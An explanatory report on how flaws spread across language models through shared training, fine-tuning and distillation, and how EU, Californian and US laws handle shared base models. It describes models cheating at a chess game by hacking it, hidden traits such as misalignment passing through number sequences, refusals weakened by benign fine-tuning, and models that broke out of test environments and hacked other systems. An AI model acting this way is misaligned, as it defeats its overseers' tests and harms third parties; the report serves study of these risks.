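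Shared training data is a likelier cause, but none of these studies isolated it. Doing so would require comparing models that have the same design and post-training but learned from different texts. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's release followed much the same pattern across subjects as the models' errors, so the models may have learned human biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five subjects, and the similarity disappeared in the later data.

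Post-training is easier to study, because researchers can compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similar mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' output was less varied than their source data, and according to Kim and colleagues this loss of variety was greater after training on human preferences. Such training evidently narrows what a single model writes, but it can explain why different companies' models are similar only if it narrows them in the same direction. That is plausible if raters everywhere like the same kinds of answer, but these studies did not test it.

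Copying is the hardest cause of shared mistakes to detect from answers alone. A company that distils a rival's model can copy that model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out copying within a company but not between companies. Jiang and colleagues list contamination from AI-written text as a possible explanation for their results and leave the question open. When two models repeat the same error, one may have learned it from the other, or both may have learned it from the same web page. Finding out which requires an experiment that controls how the models are trained.

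### Mixed models, new prompts and separate data

Using several models helps, but less than one would expect from their number. In the hiring simulation, using 20 models instead of one reduced the share of applicants who got no interview from 75 to about 20 per cent. Yet the firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy mattered more than the lost diversity.

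Averaging forecasts has similar limits. If the errors of three equally accurate, unbiased forecasters had a correlation of 0.77, as in Spiro's study, averaging their forecasts would leave 85 per cent of the squared error of one forecaster ((1 + 2 × 0.77)/3). If their errors were uncorrelated, it would leave 33 per cent. In experiments by Goel and colleagues with 12 pairs of models, a larger model gained more from training on a smaller model's labels on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

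Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which changes how a model picks its words to increase variety, but most responses from the same model to an open-ended request were still very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with prompts. Telling 15 models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and they did not test the quality of the writing.

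In a theoretical study, Cohen and colleagues considered a more basic remedy, which is to train several models so that they rarely all fail the same person. If three models learn from independent samples and each has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging someone, all three do so only 0.8 per cent of the time. With a single dataset, repeating the training with new random choices can help if those choices caused the error, but not if the data include nobody like the person misjudged. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group with unusual but good qualifications. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on it may reject all the group's members. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent.

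A buyer of finished models can't control their training data, but before relying on two models together, the buyer can compare their answers to questions with known answers. Company names are a poor guide to whether two models make the same mistakes. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

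## Transmission experiments: what a model passes on to models made from it

Researchers can test whether a flaw passes from one model to another by deliberately putting it in one model, making a second model from the first, and testing the second. The second model can start from the first one's weights, as in fine-tuning, or train on its outputs, as in distillation. The most surprising results come from experiments that combine the two methods.

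### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which Nature published in April 2026. They instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the sequences. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, according to the Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal 12 per cent of the time, so training on numbers alone can't explain the preference.

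Computer code passed on the teacher's traits as well as numbers did. When the teacher was a misaligned model, the student also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from the student's advice to a user who had had enough of their husband.

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, although both are very probably transformers.

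### One gradient step

Cloud and colleagues offered a proof that explains why the starting weights matter. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at first. The teacher takes one small training step d towards the trait, so its weights become θ₀ + d. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs on that input now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to shrink the squared difference, its own step is

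s = ηJᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two steps shows whether they point the same way:

d · s = η(Jd) · (Jd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. Moving along d lowered the teacher's loss on the trait, so the student's loss on it also falls or stays level, even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

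Suppose a model has two weights and one output, J is (3, 4), and the teacher's step is (0.1, 0). The teacher's output rises by 0.3. With η = 0.01, the student's step is 0.01 × 0.3 × (3, 4), or (0.009, 0.012). The student's first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's but by less, and its second weight changes even though the teacher's did not.

A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, J′. The product then contains (J′d) · (Jd), which can be negative, plus a term for the other differences between the models. A shared architecture gives J and J′ the same shape but not the same entries, so the guarantee no longer holds.

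The proof covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact symmetry breaks down over many steps, though part of it persists. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three that have no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to match the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

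The student then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, against 10 per cent by chance. Of its training steps, 78 per cent pointed slightly towards the digit task. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step pointing that way, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The alignment therefore caused the transfer, even though it was tiny (an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction).

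### What the student picks up

In language models, the student seems to learn mostly one direction in its internal vectors. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's vectors in a consistent direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's vectors in nearly the same direction. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the preference rarely crosses between them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the signal in the data is mostly in a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers.

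The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training with a rank-32 adapter, it named them in 50.4 per cent when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Other ranks produced a weaker effect, and full fine-tuning produced none.

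### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that full fine-tuning did transfer a preference in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. The paper also reports the most thorough test of what teacher and student need to share, using Pythia models that differ in random starting weights, training data order, or both. A run counted as successful if a student trained on number sequences preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows the success rate and the median gain in probability among successful runs.

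| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary; the proof showed only that it is sufficient. But although the models in the fourth row share an architecture and a training corpus, the typical successful run there gained less than a point. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language. The contrast was smaller in OLMo models, with median gains of 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5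 when both the start and the corpus differed.

These comparisons separate the effects of shared weights from those of shared design better than any comparison of finished products can. The same numbers that shift one model's preferences by 35 points barely affect another model with an identical architecture, so their effect depends mostly on the trained weights.

When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled text, using the same model for both no longer gave a consistent advantage, and preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly a more ordinary kind of learning, because a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and the student can copy that even if the word never appears. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens and left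 out animal names, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not stop. Between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer remained in the one direction they report.

### From owls to cheating at chess

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original study, tested more complex ones, always with a student built on the same base model as the teacher. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a text, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the teacher's was 95.2 per cent.

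In another experiment, the teacher answered in French only if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. In a chess experiment, the teacher was steered to cheat at a game that a model can win only by hacking it. The student, trained on number sequences, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for the controls.

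The chess result comes closest to a trait that would worry a developer, but it is a narrow habit in one game. Dubiński and colleagues use such tasks as stand-ins for secret loyalties or a tendency to game tests, because those are hard to produce and measure reliably. Some transfers needed favourable settings. For instance, a student learned to imitate a small random neural network from the teacher's probabilities, but not from the teacher's sampled text. The students in these experiments trained on little besides the teacher's outputs, whereas a developer would normally mix in other data and train further. The results show that complex traits can pass unseen between models with the same base, but they do not measure how often this happens in real products.

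In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. A developer who tests only for the known flaw could therefore miss a related one.

### Biases and errors after fine-tuning

Most derivative models get their parent's weights directly, so they can inherit its flaws without any hidden signal. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured how much of a model's behaviour comes from its base. The researchers tested 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on each of two instruction datasets, and treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space.

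Models with different bases were on average 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base. The corresponding difference for instruction datasets was only 4 per cent. The base therefore mattered more than the dataset, though models with the same base still differed a good deal. The architecture could have contributed, because T5 has an encoder and OLMo doesn't, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are both decoder-only.

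Gender bias can be even more persistent. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that instruction tuning partly reduced it, but that the biases of base and tuned models still had a correlation above 0.98. A reduction is compatible with a high correlation, since halving every score would leave the correlation at 1. In contrast, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) recounts several older studies in which a base model's bias did not predict its bias after fine-tuning for a specific task. Whether a bias survives apparently depends on the kind of adaptation.

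Fine-tuning can also add factual errors. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning about an invented place with a code for a name didn't cause such mistakes, which suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones. Errors already in the base model probably survive fine-tuning on unrelated material. For example, customer-service conversations are unlikely to contain anything that would correct a wrong date in medieval history. This experiment doesn't measure whether such errors survive.

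### Safety training after fine-tuning

Safety training is much less durable than these biases. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 versions of eight chat models, made by fine-tuning on five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. Three general instruction datasets caused most of the increase, with median rises of 22, 22 and 15 points when the researchers trained adapters. Training on school mathematics or medical questions mostly had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B originally fulfilled 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests. After adapter training on 1,600 ordinary instructions, it fulfilled 34 to 59 per cent, and after full fine-tuning 54 to 84 per cent.

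The size of such effects depends on what counts as unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models comply more often than they produce harmful text, because some answers that aren't refusals are still safe. Cao and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting lectures and safe alternatives separately.

They also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted probes to each original model's internal vectors and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation, compared with 87 per cent in the others. The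 models still represented the distinction, but it affected their answers less. A company that monitors requests with a probe made for the original model might therefore be able to keep using that probe on fine-tuned versions, even when it can no longer rely on their refusals.

Derived models can also inherit a base model's vulnerabilities to adversarial inputs, so a vulnerability found in a popular base model is a reason to check the models built from it.

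### Distillation between companies

Distillation between unrelated models mainly transfers what the outputs express, such as facts, style and ways of solving problems. The Qwen model, for example, learned reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Outputs can also carry opinions that a reader wouldn't notice. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that, under some conditions, normal-looking text can pass a favourable view of the UK or Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. This kind of transfer doesn't need shared weights because ordinary prose, unlike a list of numbers, can express an attitude through many small choices of wording.

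Some AI companies have accused others of copying their models in this way. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate and noted that developers routinely distil their own models, but objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs.

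In its September 2025 Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek responded to earlier suspicions that it had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. It wrote that it had not deliberately included such outputs in the base model's training data, but that some of the web pages it used contained them. That reply doesn't address Anthropic's later allegation. Anthropic's figures are for how much text the accounts obtained, and don't establish how much any model learned from it.

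In both accounts, one company's outputs can reach another company's model, either on purpose or through the web. Mistakes can spread this way even between models that share no weights.

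## Laws and official reports: what governments regulate when many systems share a model

When one model's flaws can end up in thousands of products, lawmakers have to decide who must look for those flaws. The main laws so far attach duties to a mix of the computation used in training, what a model can do, the model itself, and particular uses, but not to the type of network. Neither the European Union's AI Act of 2024 nor SB 53, the law on advanced models that California passed in 2025, contains the word "transformer".

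The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record "the architecture and number of parameters" in documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. The office can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for details that neither company publishes, but no duty depends on the answer. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act also offers an "architecture-based approach" to estimating training compute, which uses the model's dimensions instead of the number of chips and how long they ran.

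### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. It becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface.

As a working test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The model's provider, usually the developer, must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

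The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that create systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. One ground for designation is wide reach, which the Act presumes once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This threshold is the closest the Act comes to regulating a monoculture, though it measures a model's number of customers rather than its share of any market.

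The legal duties for a system depend mainly on what it is used for, so two systems running on the same weights could be subject to different rules. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider has to manage risks, check the data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The provider of an ordinary customer-service chatbot mostly has to make clear that the chatbot is a machine.

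The Commission gained its powers to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The amendments would keep the division between models and systems, but would let the AI Office supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

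### A recruitment firm fine-tunes Llama 3 8B

Suppose a recruitment firm in Lyon fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on 300 million tokens of old job applications and sells the result as a screening tool. The firm now has weights that nobody else has. It may also have become the provider of a general-purpose model, depending on how much it changed the model.

According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

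By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the two amounts are

original: 6 × 8.03 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

fine-tune: 6 × 8.03 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 17,000 times what the firm used. To reach it, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. If the firm could not know the original figure, the threshold under the guidelines for a model of this kind would be a third of 10²³ FLOP, which is still 2,300 times what it used. Meta therefore keeps the duties for the model. The firm has the duties of a provider of a high-risk system because of the tool's purpose.

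If the firm did pass the threshold, its duties as a model provider would cover only the modification, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) by Orrick, another law firm. Orrick adds that the rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later changes to its own model are part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, Google's DiffusionGemma, which revises whole blocks of text, could count as the same model as Gemma 4, from which it was derived.

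According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so the high threshold is deliberate. It spares thousands of small firms from documenting a model they didn't design. But the threshold is based on compute, and fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with very little of it. Cao and colleagues badly weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by fine-tuning it on 1,600 ordinary instructions. Assuming 500 tokens per instruction and one pass through the data, this took about one 19-millionth of the compute used to train the original model.

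The one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change, so the Commission could still argue that a fine-tune that used little compute changed a model's systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a firm far below a third has good reason to feel safe from enforcement.

As post-training grows, some companies that modify existing models may cross the threshold of a third of the original compute. Cursor's Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is a possible example, because a company that runs reinforcement learning at scale on someone else's open model could plausibly use that much.

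### What a compute threshold measures

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer knows it before training ends, it is a single number, and it has roughly tracked models' ability. The same six-operation estimate shows where three familiar models fall.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | no |
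| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes |

DeepSeek V3's pretraining used only a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, yet the model became the base for DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. V3 stayed below the threshold because it is a mixture of experts. If every token had passed through all 671 billion weights, the same training would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So although no law names an architecture, a compute threshold favours some over others. Anything that gets more ability from each operation, whether sparse experts, recurrent layers or better data, lowers a model's compute relative to the threshold without making it less capable.

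Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after training on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3 was trained on. It would need ten times as many tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Better evidence about closed models came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied in the thread that the biggest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

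Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if one of its models had exceeded that threshold, and would have to publish its general safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for new frontier models, so most of the year's Claude releases would not have needed one. The EU's presumption applies from a threshold ten times lower and may well cover them all. Kaplan's statement doesn't settle that, because "less than 10²⁶" could also mean less than 10²⁵.

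Lowering the American threshold would also cause problems. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, objected to a draft federal bill that set the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point that coverage would grow. Epoch AI, a research group, identified xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in its data, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection relies on the kind of outside estimate that Kaplan calls too high, at least for Claude.

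A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss capable ones. As spending grows, more companies exceed the threshold with models that no longer stand out. Meanwhile, better methods let others reach the same abilities with compute below it. If methods improved threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ a little over two years later. The laws anticipate this to some extent. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027.

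Developers have discussed a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit to limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Loss would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. Pretraining loss also measures only the base model, so it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. And because it is an average, it can hide a failure at a particular skill.

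The main worry in the thread was that if frontier models need less compute than people assumed, a secret project would be easier to hide under international agreements that would verify compute. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities themselves need, and nobody has published a figure for that.

### California and three proposals in Congress

SB 53 adds a second test, based on the developer's revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

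Under California's law, someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model is a frontier developer only if their own training reaches 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that applies to everyone else. The EU's threshold for modifiers rises with the original model's training compute. The recruitment firm in Lyon would fall far below both thresholds. New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

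Three serious AI bills are pending in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main lever | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
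| FRONTIER Act | evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | approval before release | independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | safety standards, tests before internal or external deployment, liability | government evaluators inside the companies |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, scaled its duties to the developer's size and applied to only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also sought to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. By December that had changed. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider this act the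 strongest of the three proposals, but they think its biggest problem is delay, since most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

Two parts of the SAFE AI Act matter particularly for shared models. The Act would require a model to be tested before its developer uses it, even internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Courts would have to decide how far that liability extends when a customer has retrained the model. An injured person would want to know whether the fault came from the base weights or the fine-tuning, but current lineage tests can show which models descend from which but not which ancestor caused a particular mistake.

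### What financial authorities have measured

Bank supervisors worry that many banks may depend on one supplier and fail together when it fails. A separate worry is that banks may make the same decisions because their models produce similar outputs, even if every supplier keeps running.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services – 2024*. A third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of those the firms named, up from 18 per cent. For cloud services, the top three accounted for 73 per cent.

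Those figures are weaker evidence about language models than they seem, because they cover all AI, including older methods for detecting fraud, and foundation models made up only 17 per cent of uses. Two banks that name the same supplier may also run different weights. Only 2 per cent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, which limits how fast a shared mistake could spread without human review. The survey is also two years old, and the field changes quickly.

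Authorities have published warnings about correlated decisions, but not measurements of them. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The Board named dependence on a few suppliers and correlated markets among the main vulnerabilities. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, and that a weakness common to widely used models might lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit.

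To put the second scenario into numbers, suppose ten equally large lenders each estimate the default rate on a type of loan, with a typical error of 1 percentage point. If their errors are independent, the typical error in the average estimate is about 0.3 points (1/√10), because some lenders guess too high and others too low. If they all use one model and share its error, the typical error in the average is still 1 point. A case between these two is more realistic, given the evidence that different companies' models share wrong answers, but that evidence comes from exam questions and résumés. Nobody has measured how correlated the models' errors are on live credit decisions.

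Financial law goes further than AI law on shared services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors oversee technology suppliers that the financial sector could not easily do without. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank's dependence on a language model may still fall partly under these rules if the model runs in one of the listed clouds, but a faulty model update is a different kind of failure from a data centre outage.

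### The argument from homogenization

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford, makes the best-known argument for starting with the base model. It introduced the term "foundation model" for models like GPT-3 that people adapt to many tasks, and described homogenization in three steps: machine learning let many applications share learning algorithms, deep learning let them share architectures, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. An improvement to that model could then benefit every application at once, and a defect could pass to every model adapted from it.

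Only the third step supports a duty on base models. If thousands of products merely had the same architecture, its designers would know nothing about the flaws in each product's weights, and there would be nobody useful to regulate. A shared base model, however, has a developer that chose the training data, which downstream companies usually can't inspect, and that has the staff and chips to test the model. Testing once also takes far less work. If a serious evaluation takes ten specialists a month, testing one base model takes ten person-months, while testing a thousand derivatives separately takes more than 800 person-years.

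One fix reaches many products when they share a hosted model, but when they run on downloaded weights, the developer can only publish a corrected version. Each fine-tuned copy keeps the old flaw until its owner repeats the fine-tuning on the new base. An adapter is smaller but no easier to update, because its two matrices were fitted to the old weights and may have a different effect when added to new ones. Some biases survive fine-tuning well, but safety training often doesn't, so although it is what regulators would most like to fix at the source, it is among the least likely properties to reach the product intact.

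Testing a base model can't establish that versions fine-tuned from it are safe. Developers can address part of this problem by testing what an ill-intentioned user could make. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. This bounds the worst case for some abilities, but a recruiter's fine-tuned model could still rank women lower, which only a test of the recruiter's own tool can reveal.

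A recall order also does little once people have copied the weights. The Commission can make a provider take an open model off its download page, but that does not remove the copies people already have. This seems to me a reason to check models before release, as the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts do. Opponents of base-model rules may instead take it as proof that such rules are futile. Requiring approval before release is hardest on those who publish weights for anyone to study, and they cannot fix a mistake later by updating a server.

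Another objection is that harm depends on use. The same weights may be used to write limericks in one product and reject job applicants in another, and a rule strict enough for the second would be far too strict for the first. This is right for harms like unfair hiring, and the AI Act regulates the use. But the objection applies poorly to harms that don't require an approved product. Someone seeking help with a pathogen won't register that purpose, and Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems with no customer involved.

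I find the EU AI Act's division of labour between model rules and high-risk rules sounder than relying on either alone, but it leaves a gap. A company might fine-tune an open model into a chatty companion app, using a few thousand friendly conversations. That takes far less than a third of the original training compute, so the company doesn't count as the model's provider, and the app may not count as high-risk. The fine-tuned model may answer dangerous requests that the base model refused when its developer tested it, but under either set of rules, neither the developer nor the company has a clear duty to check.
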